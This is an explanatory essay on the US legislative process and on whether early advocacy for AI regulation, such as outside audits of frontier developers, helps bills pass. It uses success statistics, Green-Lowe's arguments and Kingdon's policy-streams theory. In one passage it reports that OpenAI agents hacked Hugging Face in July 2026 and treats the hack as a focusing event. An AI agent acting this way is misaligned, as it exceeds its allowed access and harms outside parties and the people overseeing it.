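# Does advocating for AI policies early make them more likely to pass? Timing and legislative success

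## What does a bill have to get through to become law?

Advocates of AI regulation in the United States disagree about when to push for it. Some think that campaigning for a law before legislators are ready to pass it makes it more likely to pass later, because members of Congress get used to the idea and will have a finished draft when they want one. Others think an early push alerts opponents and uses up goodwill. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing what steps a bill must go through and how few bills become law.

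Advocacy is work intended to get a policy adopted, such as meeting legislators, drafting bills, building coalitions and campaigning in public. Policy research is the separate work of determining what a good rule would look like, though the same organisation may do both. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not which side they take. In a September 2026 poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but someone can hold that view and still vote mainly on the price of groceries. Enactment is when a bill becomes law. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

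### From introduction to signature

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so an advocacy group that writes one has to find a member willing to sponsor it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages that usually follow, but cautions that many bills do not go through them in the standard order.

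A bill first goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and the Senate has a similar process. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get a hearing (an optional public session with invited witnesses) or a markup. At a markup, committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. The chair can also put forward a new draft instead of a bill a member has already introduced, so an idea can advance under a new number and sponsor.

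A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, but many bills on the calendars never reach the floor. House majority leaders largely decide which ones do. Most of the bills they schedule go through "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting to approve the bill. For most of the others, the House Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes terms of debate for each bill, and a simple majority can then pass it.

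Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Opponents can filibuster by prolonging debate, or threatening to, until three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 of 100 senators) votes to limit it. Taking up a bill generally requires the same three-fifths vote, unless every senator consents. Certain budget bills are exempt. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so an AI bill with only Democratic support would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

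Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version; otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. According to the tables in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024), presidents vetoed 24 bills between 2009 and 2022, and Congress overrode two of those vetoes. Because overrides are so rare, the Congressional Research Service points out, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process, so the veto power matters more than the low number of vetoes suggests. This constraint is fairly strong for AI, since President Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the industry, and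 the incoming Democratic majorities are well below two-thirds in both chambers.

### How many bills pass, and where the rest stop

According to Brookings, members of the 2021–22 Congress introduced 9,806 bills in the House and 5,428 in the Senate. Each chamber passed about 9% as many bills as its members had introduced, and 365 bills became law, or 2.4% of the total. In 1947–48, about one bill in eight became law, although a third of those laws were private laws, which benefit particular people and have since almost disappeared. The average public law also grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 pages in 2021–22.

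More recent figures are lower still. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a page from a bill-tracking service, lists 19,835 measures introduced in the Congress that began in January 2025 and 140 completed by early November 2026. The National Archives' *Public Laws*, the official list, had 149 laws by 23 November, with about six weeks of that Congress left. LegiScan's totals appear to include resolutions that cannot become law, which slightly lowers its percentages. For 2021–22, it shows the same 365 laws as Brookings but about 2,600 more measures introduced.

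State legislatures can enact a much larger share of their bills. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* reports that the governor signed 1,453 of the 13,375 bills introduced in New York's 2023–24 session.

| Legislature | Introduced | Became law | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1947–48 | 10,797 | 1,364 | 12.6% | Brookings |
| Congress, 2021–22 | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% | Brookings |
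| Congress, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% | LegiScan |
| Congress, 2025 to early November 2026 | 19,835 | 140 | 0.7% | LegiScan |
| New York, 2023–24 | 13,375 | 1,453 | 10.9% | Reinvent Albany |

This comparison somewhat overstates New York's advantage, because Reinvent Albany counted a bill once if members had introduced it in both houses, while the federal figures count each version separately. But even if every federal bill in 2021–22 had had a matching version in the other chamber, the federal success rate would still have been under 5%. About half of New York's bills had a sponsor in only one house and so could not become law. Of those introduced in both, 22% became law. The governor also vetoed 243 bills that had passed both houses, about one in seven of those that reached the governor's desk.

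In Congress, most bills stop in committee. The political scientists Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, found that about 550 Senate bills per Congress got any action beyond committee between 2017 and 2023. Senators introduced roughly 3,900 to 5,400 bills in each of those Congresses, so about 85–90% got no further than committee. The Senate also received more than 700 House-passed bills in each Congress and took no action on 56% to 61% of them. In each Congress, 28% of the House-passed bills became law as standalone bills, and only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor, where filibusters happen.

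The filibuster can stop a bill before it reaches the floor. A committee chair who can see that a bill will never get 60 votes has little reason to hold a markup on it, and the bill is then counted as having died in committee.

The 2% figure is also not a good estimate of any particular AI bill's chances. Legislators introduce bills for many reasons, including, according to Reinvent Albany, to please donors and get press. The figure is probably far too low for a bill that a committee chair wants to pass, and too high for one introduced mainly to get press coverage.

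### Bills that lapse, and bills inside other bills

A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. When that Congress ends, all pending bills lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them and start again from committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer before that date, when they lose their majority, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

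Legislators commonly reintroduce bills that fail. Volden and Wiseman note that many of the House bills that died on the Senate floor became law in later Congresses. Fewer than a third of the House members serving in 2018 had seen one of their bills signed in their first term, according to Roll Call's *It Can Take Years for a Lawmaker to Get a Bill Enacted*, and Sander Levin of Michigan, who arrived in 1983, waited 23 years. State legislators also try again. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Fiefia told a panel that he will bring it back next session. Cases like Levin's show that a long wait does not rule out enactment. It is harder to establish whether the earlier attempts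 contributed anything, and researchers have tried to find out by tracing the wording of old bills into new laws.

Many proposals also become law as part of another bill. Congress has to fund the government, and it passes a defence authorisation act every year to set military policy. Members are very reluctant to let these "must-pass" bills fail, which makes the bills attractive places to attach other proposals. The defence act of December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages and included 40 other bills, one of them on first aid kits for police. The count of 40 comes from *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, an opinion piece in The Fulcrum by GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation. GovTrack counts 196 bills as enacted in 2025, compared with 61 signed laws.

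Congress is increasingly passing bills by folding them into larger ones. Among Senate bills that got past committee, Volden and Wiseman found 36 that became law this way in 2017–18 and 102 in 2021–22. For the following Congress, the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports more than 200 laws passed on their own and about another 200 bills folded into larger ones. Counts of folded-in bills are less certain than the official totals because they depend on judgements about how much wording two bills must share to count as the same. Still, anyone who looks only at the list of signed laws could miss half or more of the proposals Congress adopted.

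An AI proposal that fails as a stand-alone bill may still become law in the same Congress as part of another bill. Lau and colleagues reported that in November 2026 members of both parties were pressing to add limits on AI chip exports to China to that year's defence act, using text from several bills that had not passed separately. This route favours proposals already drafted as legislative text. It also makes credit hard to assign, because a provision can become law without a separate vote or a sponsor's name on it.

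### Agenda, enactment and effect

People who claim that advocacy "worked" often confuse three different outcomes. One is reaching the agenda, which happens when legislators give a proposal serious attention, for example by holding a hearing or scheduling a vote. A proposal can get this far without becoming law. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill dealing partly with the energy costs of data centres, but amendments and a final vote were still to come, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

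A bill is enacted when the executive signs it or the legislature overrides a veto. The law takes effect when its duties begin to bind, which may be much later. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that on 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a frontier AI law modelled on those of California and New York. Companies do not have to comply with it until the start of 2027.

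Legislators can change their minds after enacting a law, before or after it takes effect. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) gives two examples. California postponed one of its AI transparency laws from January to August 2026. Colorado enacted the first general state AI law in 2024, though the governor voiced reservations when he signed it, and the state later replaced it with a narrower one. Colorado's 2024 law would count as a success for early advocacy if the measure is enactment, but it might not if the measure is which rules companies end up following.

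### US AI law in December 2026

Three states have frontier AI laws, but there is no comprehensive federal law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks (developers' published accounts of how they manage risks) and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and Illinois adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order meant to halt state regulation and prepare for pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. But the framework the White House published in March 2026 imposes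 no duties and pre-empts nothing, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. An accord Trump signed in September with the heads of leading AI companies is voluntary. On 4 December AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress with no clear consensus on their core ideas, and that lawmakers had not decided whether to pre-empt the states. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered, who included an industry representative and a privacy advocate, predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because several states had already acted.

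## What is the argument for advocating AI policies now?

In a series of essays in May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe made one of the fullest cases for advocating AI policies early. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most capable AI systems. He had a stake in the conclusion, because he was asking readers to donate to CAIP, which had about $150,000 left, enough to operate until the end of that month.

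Green-Lowe directed his argument at people who agreed that AI was dangerous but preferred to fund research. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. People who wanted to delay building up advocacy said that nobody could be sure which policies would help, that nobody knew how to advocate for them well, and that the movement had too few experienced political figures. Green-Lowe thought that none of these reasons justified waiting.

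Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass a strong law soon. He wrote that CAIP aimed to make its proposals "comfortable, serious, and well-understood" so that members would have a plan ready when something made them want to act. He believed that advocates had already wasted one such opportunity. In spring 2023, warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alarmed Congress, but people worried about AI safety had no concrete policy to offer and no network to lobby for one.

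### The five premises

The case for acting at once has five premises:

1. Competent advocacy rarely does harm.
2. More resources raise a campaign's chance of success, on average.
3. Companies will oppose a bill whenever a legislator introduces it, so delay does not avoid opposition.
4. Advocates acquire skill and relationships only through practice.
5. Laws take years to pass and take effect.

Green-Lowe concedes that a bad advocate can do damage, for example by telling congressional staff that only an idiot would support further AI development, but he thinks ordinary politeness prevents this. He worries more about partisanship, because if people associate AI safety with one party, the other may reject it for that reason alone. His remedies are about four hours of training per person, hiring from both parties and endorsing bills with sponsors from both. Some readers objected that advocates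 had already alienated Republicans by working with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023. He replied that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan, and that his real point was that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. That claim is quite a bit narrower than his original premise, because it covers only what careful advocates do, and they don't control who else campaigns for the same cause.

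Green-Lowe bases the premise about resources on a thought experiment in which a donor adds 30% to a campaign's budget before anyone knows how the campaign will end. The campaign can now buy more advertising, hire better lobbyists and support more volunteers, so he thinks the only reasonable prediction is that its odds improve. Any single campaign can still fail through bad luck, which he illustrates with two efforts from 2001. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, backed President Bush's tax cuts, which became law. Families USA and the Kaiser Foundation, two health organisations, backed a Patients' Bill of Rights that Congress was seriously considering that summer. After the attacks of September 11, national attention moved to security and Congress dropped the bill. Green-Lowe sees no meaningful difference between the two efforts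 apart from luck.

The tax cuts and the patients' bill also differed in other ways, though. The tax cuts went through the budget process, which is exempt from the filibuster. The House and Senate had passed conflicting versions of the patients' bill and still had to agree on one. Green-Lowe also counts the No Child Left Behind Act, an education law, among the successes that came before the attacks, but Congress only finished it in December 2001, so the attacks displaced one domestic bill but not another. The example does support the modest point that a failed campaign is weak evidence that campaigning is useless. It can't show how much the Chamber of Commerce added to the chances of a tax cut that the president already wanted.

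### Would the opposition have come anyway?

Green-Lowe argues that delay does not avoid opposition, because technology companies already have lobbyists in place. In 2024 Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, or 299 in total. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, has the same figure for OpenAI, up from three in 2023. Most of the 299 would have their jobs even if nobody advocated AI safety, because the companies also fight over copyright, electricity and privacy. A bill takes months to get through committees and both chambers, so at least one lobbyist will notice it in time for a public relations firm to plan and run a campaign, which can take only a couple of weeks. Opponents therefore appear soon after the bill does, and observers conclude that the bill created them, but Green-Lowe thinks the same companies would have fought it a year later too.

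One reader thought the number exaggerated the conflict, because outside lobbyists work for many clients. In 2024, several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. Green-Lowe agreed that headcount is a poor measure of influence, but he had meant it to count the people in a position to spot a bill, and it seems fine for that purpose.

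Corporate lobbying has grown since he wrote. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted 89 lobbyists for Meta in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 for a different set of companies, which leaves out Amazon and adds Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying between July and September 2026. Their filings total $5.79 million, but because of differences in accounting, a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than its figure for a year earlier.

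As Green-Lowe would predict, much of this growth has little to do with safety bills. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists who named data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025 (reported in Sludge, 2026). Not all of the growth is opposition to regulation, either. Anthropic's filing included chip export controls and a bill to make data centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay, though readers can't tell from a filing alone which side a company took.

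If opposition were equally strong whenever a bill appeared, that would remove one reason to wait, but it would not be a reason to hurry. The growth in lobbying is a better reason, because a campaign that started in 2026 faced richer and better-staffed companies than one that started in 2024. But this argument holds only if lobbying would have grown whatever advocates did, and critics such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht argue that a badly timed push can strengthen opponents.

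Green-Lowe adds that silence has its own risks. If advocates warned about AI for years without proposing a law, people would start to doubt that they meant it. If they kept the danger to themselves, people would later ask why they had hidden it. Both arguments seem plausible. They support speaking publicly and having some proposal, but they don't establish how hard to push it.

### What practice produces

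Most people who understand AI risk deeply are computer scientists or philosophers, and few have worked in politics. Green-Lowe compares learning politics by writing white papers to learning paediatrics by publishing in medical journals. To learn politics, advocates have to pitch ideas to politicians, organise volunteers and find out whether journalists will print a quote. They also have to get to know allies before those allies will trust them.

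CAIP's record gives some idea of what two years of practice can produce. Green-Lowe reports that its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, typically seeing each office for half an hour about once a quarter. Many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposal, because offices prefer to support bills that can pass. To answer, CAIP had to keep in touch with industry, academics and rival advocates. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Several offices invited it to suggest AI provisions for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

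None of the bills that CAIP edited passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Few bills pass in any Congress, so this is not much evidence against CAIP's work. The meetings and edits are evidence that CAIP had access, but it is hard to say how much that access would have changed a law.

Green-Lowe also acknowledges that inexperienced advocates could start with less controversial policies, or in state legislatures, where competition is weaker. The need for practice is therefore a reason to do some kind of advocacy now, but a weaker reason to campaign now for the law one most wants, since beginners could learn on something else first.

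### How long would a law take?

Green-Lowe starts his timeline with the best case, a bill introduced in May 2025 with passionate support from both parties. He thinks Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it. The agency in charge would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write regulations. The regulations would take effect a few months later, to give companies time to prepare. He estimates that the rules would be working by about October 2027. More than two-thirds of those 29 months come after enactment.

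No such support existed in May 2025. Green-Lowe guessed that well-funded groups would need three years to build an effective mass movement, so the first changes in company behaviour would come some time in 2030. The intermediate dates below follow from the durations he gives.

| Step | Support already exists | Advocates must first build a movement |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | May 2025 | May 2025 |
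| Congress takes up the bill | May 2025 | About May 2028 |
| Congress passes it | November 2025 to February 2026 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rules change company behaviour | About October 2027 | 2030 |

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the best case did not happen. If a bill with the same level of support appeared in January 2027, when the new Congress meets, the same schedule would produce working rules around June 2029.

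Recent forecasts of AI progress are much shorter than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, rules from the best-case bill of May 2025 would have taken effect in about the same year as the superhuman researcher arrived, and rules that depended on a mass movement would arrive about three years later.

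These forecasts can move a lot in a few months. The biggest reason for the November change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a probability under 4% for a speed-up that large by November. Earlier in the year, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for a less demanding milestone, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone planning a three-year campaign probably shouldn't treat any of these dates as fixed.

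Green-Lowe's own deadline depends less on a particular year. He argues that rules must pass while AI companies are still weak enough for the federal government to control. Once a company runs software that the military depends on, or has automated much of the workforce, threats to regulate it become less credible. Waiting therefore weakens the government's position even if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) takes longer than the forecasters expect.

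If the short forecasts are right, delay does more harm, but a slow campaign is also more likely to finish too late to matter. Someone who accepts both Green-Lowe's schedule and the 2027 forecasts should probably favour laws that bind companies quickly over laws that need a new agency first. Illinois gave companies about six months to comply after the governor signed its frontier AI law, while Green-Lowe allowed 20 months or more for the equivalent federal step. Congress could save some of that time by writing duties into the law itself, but it would then have to settle technical details that it usually leaves to regulators.

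### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Advocating now makes a policy more likely to pass" could mean any of the following:

- **Advocacy helps.** A bill has a better chance with a campaign than without one.
- **Advocacy now helps more than the same effort later.** The comparison is with saving the money and staff time for a better moment.
- **The gain outweighs the costs.** These include whatever else the money and people could have achieved, and any chance that the campaign backfires.

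Someone can believe that advocacy helps and still think that advocates should wait, because the same money might help more later. In an invented example, a bill has a 5% chance of passing with no campaign, a 7% chance if donors spend $1 million on it this year, and a 10% chance if they wait three years to spend the $1 million.

| Premise | Advocacy helps | Now helps more than later | Gain outweighs costs |
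|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competent advocacy rarely does harm | Supports | No support | Supports, by reducing one cost |
| 2. More resources raise the odds | Supports | No support | No support |
| 3. Opposition comes whenever a bill does | No support | Removes a reason to wait | No support |
| 4. Skill comes only from practice | Some support | Supports | No support |
| 5. Laws take years | No support | Supports, if there is a deadline | No support |

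The point about resources is the weakest support for advocating now. An extra 30% should raise a campaign's odds in both 2025 and 2028, so the thought experiment doesn't help the donor choose between those years. It also doesn't show whether the improvement is worth the money.

Timing matters because advocates improve with practice and lawmaking is slow. An advocate who starts in 2025 has two years of contacts by 2027 that someone starting then would lack. Slow lawmaking is a reason to start early only if a law passed after some date would be much less useful, because otherwise starting late would just delay the same law.

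However, the same effort may soon achieve far more. After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin suggested in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that willingness to act on AI could predictably become 10 or 100 times greater, probably after another alarming incident. He still wants some people to work on policy now, for the direct benefit and to build experience and relationships. But he wants many others to draft good legislation in advance, while they have time to think carefully.

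If Wiblin is right about the size of the change, an hour spent lobbying a reluctant senator today is worth much less than an hour with the same senator after the incident. But nobody will have much time to draft bills carefully in the days after a disaster. It may therefore be better to draft bills and get to know congressional staff now than later, while the same may not be true of expensive public campaigns. Green-Lowe's essays recommend all of these together, although the case for each is different.

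Green-Lowe gives only some of the numbers needed to judge whether the gain outweighs the costs. He estimates that the rules CAIP wanted would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, but that is the value of having the law. The value of advocacy is that amount multiplied by the change advocacy makes to the probability of enactment, which he does not estimate.

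On Green-Lowe's figures, raising the chance of enactment by only two in a million would be worth more than the roughly $1.6 million CAIP needed each year. By the same arithmetic, a campaign that lowered the chance by two in a million would do more damage than its budget is worth. The conclusion therefore depends much less on the budget than on whether advocacy raises or lowers the odds. This means the argument relies heavily on the premise that competent advocacy rarely does harm, which Green-Lowe defends mainly from his own experience. The calculation also doesn't show that advocacy was the best use of the $1.6 million.

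### What became of CAIP and its bill

CAIP shut down for lack of funding soon after the appeal, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. It had started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and only reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Eight funders had turned it down, according to Green-Lowe. Some said they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. People familiar with the organisation thought it had hired too quickly and put some staff in jobs that did not suit them.

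CAIP's closure complicates the argument from practice. Relationships with congressional staff help only while someone is paid to maintain them, and Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships and make things harder for later advocates. An organization that starts early and then closes may have less lasting effect than one that starts later with secure funding.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) left a finished draft bill, first published in April 2024. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have created a federal agency for frontier AI, with monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers. A year later, CAIP revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

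The revised version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy [CAIP], 2025). Developers above that threshold would have needed a permit before deploying a frontier system. To get one, they would have needed independent auditors to certify that the system's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate, and a new Frontier AI Administration could have demanded more. The bill also set minimum security standards for AI data centres and would have let groups of people sue over AI disasters that caused them at least $1 billion in damage. In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP offered to help congressional offices adapt whichever parts they wanted.

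Similar ideas were in Congress by the middle of 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft bill that would subject frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to audits by independent organisations licensed by a Commerce Department centre. In July, members of both chambers introduced bills to require testing before deployment and a way to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). CAIP may have had some influence on these proposals, but the resemblance is weak evidence that it did. Airlines and bus companies have faced government audits for decades, so a congressional office could easily have thought of AI audits without reading CAIP's draft.

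## How does a policy idea become acceptable to legislators?

Green-Lowe hoped that regular meetings would make CAIP's proposals familiar enough for Congress to use when something alarmed it. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed a similar theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why the US government takes up some ideas and ignores others. Kingdon thought that specialists usually have to work on an idea for a long time before politicians will adopt it, and that politicians are willing to adopt it only for short periods. If he was right, some early work on AI policy is close to essential, though perhaps not the kind campaigners have in mind.

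### Problems, policies and politics

Kingdon rejected the textbook order of policymaking, in which politicians notice a problem, officials research the options and politicians choose the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that politicians' attention moves from one problem to the next faster than anyone can design a good law, so someone has to develop the solution before politicians want it. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run at the same time and mostly separately.

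In the problem stream, people compete to convince politicians that the government should fix some condition. They point to worsening statistics, failing programmes and focusing events (sudden, visible events such as disasters or scandals). In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups develop proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in party control, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

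Some advocates, for example, propose that outside auditors check frontier developers' safety measures. AI companies have long judged the safety of their own models. Kingdon would call that a condition, which becomes a problem only when someone persuades legislators that it needs fixing. The advocates got an opportunity to do this in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The advocates could argue that a company whose tests go this wrong shouldn't be the only one checking them.

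Other people could describe the same hack as a computer crime, or as a reason to stop training such models. *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) calls this ambiguity and distinguishes it from uncertainty, which more information can reduce. Its example is COVID-19, which politicians could treat as a matter of public health, civil rights or the economy however much data they had. So alarm about AI doesn't automatically create support for audits. Advocates also have to convince legislators that audits would deal with whatever alarmed them.

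### Softening up

Kingdon used the term "softening up" for the slow work of getting legislators and experts used to an idea before it can pass. Advocates discuss the idea over lunch, circulate papers, testify at hearings and draft bills, while other specialists criticise it and suggest changes. The idea changes along the way, often becoming smaller and cheaper. Kingdon thought the ideas most likely to survive could pass five tests, which the table applies to outside audits.

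| Kingdon's test | How outside audits do |
|---|---|
| Would it work in practice? | Uncertain, and it depends on what auditors have to certify |
| Does it fit the values of specialists in the field? | Fairly well, since governments already audit airlines and bus companies |
| Is the cost tolerable? | Probably, if the law covers only the largest developers |
| Will the public accept it? | Probably, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast |
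| Are elected officials likely to be receptive? | Yes in Illinois, which has enacted audits; unclear in Congress |

Practicality is probably the weakest point. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company followed its own safety plan. Certifying that safeguards are adequate, as CAIP's 2025 bill required, is much harder because experts disagree on how to measure adequacy. Small differences in what a law demands can greatly affect how practical it is. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, when Britain privatised its state-owned industries, technical feasibility was less of a problem for telecoms than for railways, although the policy was nominally the same.

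The audit proposals have changed roughly as Kingdon would expect. CAIP's 2025 revision seems to require less new bureaucracy than its 2024 draft, and the draft that circulated in Congress in 2026 seems to require even less. The separate drafters may simply have faced the same political constraints.

Concrete proposals also seem to do better than general concerns. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The documents mentioned ethics strikingly often, but their broad statements frequently did not lead to specific policies. Schiff suggests that privacy did relatively well because officials thought technical fixes could address it, while proposals to reduce inequality conflicted with American political values. These explanations are tentative, and the documents predate ChatGPT. The findings still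 give advocates some reason to ask for an audit with a defined scope instead of asking Congress to "make AI safe".

Kingdon's account supports two of Green-Lowe's points about starting early. Established groups of specialists may resist proposals from inexperienced advocates, so advocates should benefit from having been around for a while. Cairney and Zahariadis also say that politicians may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution already exists. If so, a finished proposal can help attract the attention its authors are waiting for. But this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the streams are separate, and an advocate probably shouldn't count on a proposal having this effect.

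### When the streams meet

A policy window is a short period in which politicians are unusually likely to take up a proposal. Herweg and colleagues describe two kinds. A problem window can open when a statistic gets much worse or a crisis draws attention, especially if the government fears losing the next election over it. A political window can open when a new government takes office or the national mood appears to change. Policy research and good drafts cannot open either kind of window by themselves.

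Someone then has to promote the proposal while the window is open. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people or groups who invest time and reputation in promoting a proposal and linking it to a problem. He wrote that they "lie in wait" near government with their solutions ready. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them.

The arguments an advocate needs depend on whether a problem or a political change has opened the policy window. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) distinguishes fitting a worked-out solution to a recognised problem from using a political moment to promote a favourite proposal. After the Hugging Face hack, an advocate of audits had to explain how auditors could have caught the failure. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the same advocate could tell Democratic leaders that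 audits fit their programme. An advocate preparing early would want both arguments, and probably some contacts in both parties, because nobody knows which kind of window will open first.

Illinois shows that a state can act without waiting for a dramatic AI incident. The governor signed the state's audit requirement in early July 2026, so legislators had passed the bill before they could react to the hack. They could also draw on the California and New York laws.

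### Getting on the agenda and getting a decision

Kingdon mainly explained how ideas reach the agenda, not how they become law. In *Straightening the three streams* (2015), Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer therefore split the process in two. During the agenda window, a policy entrepreneur tries to get politicians to consider a proposal. If that works, a decision window opens, and someone has to gather enough votes to pass the proposal.

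The most important person in the decision window usually holds office. This person, whom Herweg and colleagues call a political entrepreneur, may offer concessions or combine several measures into one deal. An outside group can help with drafting and contacts but can't trade votes.

Illinois has passed an AI audit requirement, while in Congress the idea has at most become acceptable to legislators. The most likely way to get audits through Congress may be a deal on pre-emption, in which federal law would override state AI laws. AI companies want relief from differing state rules, and some legislators want federal safety requirements, so a sponsor could offer one in exchange for the other. Advocates would then have to decide whether a federal audit rule was worth losing the state laws. The deal would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it.

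A later revision makes finished drafts look somewhat less valuable. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Øvald, which found that the agenda window produces commitments to act rather than completed proposals. Coalition-builders then bargain over the content. If Congress works this way, members could commit to "independent checks on AI" and only later decide who does the checking and what happens if a company fails. An early draft would give them wording to start from, but its authors would need to stay involved during the bargaining, and CAIP had closed by then.

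### Can anyone test this?

The main criticism of Kingdon's framework is that it fits almost any outcome. Suppose Congress passes an audit law in 2027. A follower of Kingdon could say that years of softening up had prepared the idea and that a hack or an election opened a window. If Congress passes nothing, the same person could say that the streams never met. To test the framework, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a window and which proposals are ready for it, and then check whether the ready ones pass more often.

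Researchers have used the framework widely but have not often done this. One review, which Cairney and Zahariadis summarise, found 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014. They covered at least 65 countries, and 132 of them concerned the United States. Paul Cairney and Michael Jones assessed this literature in 2016 and found that it had contributed to both policy theory and empirical research, but that the two contributions remained remarkably separate. The hundreds of case studies had therefore done less to test or improve the theory than their number would suggest. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017), Cairney wrote that most scholars apply the framework superficially and don't connect its concepts to their results.

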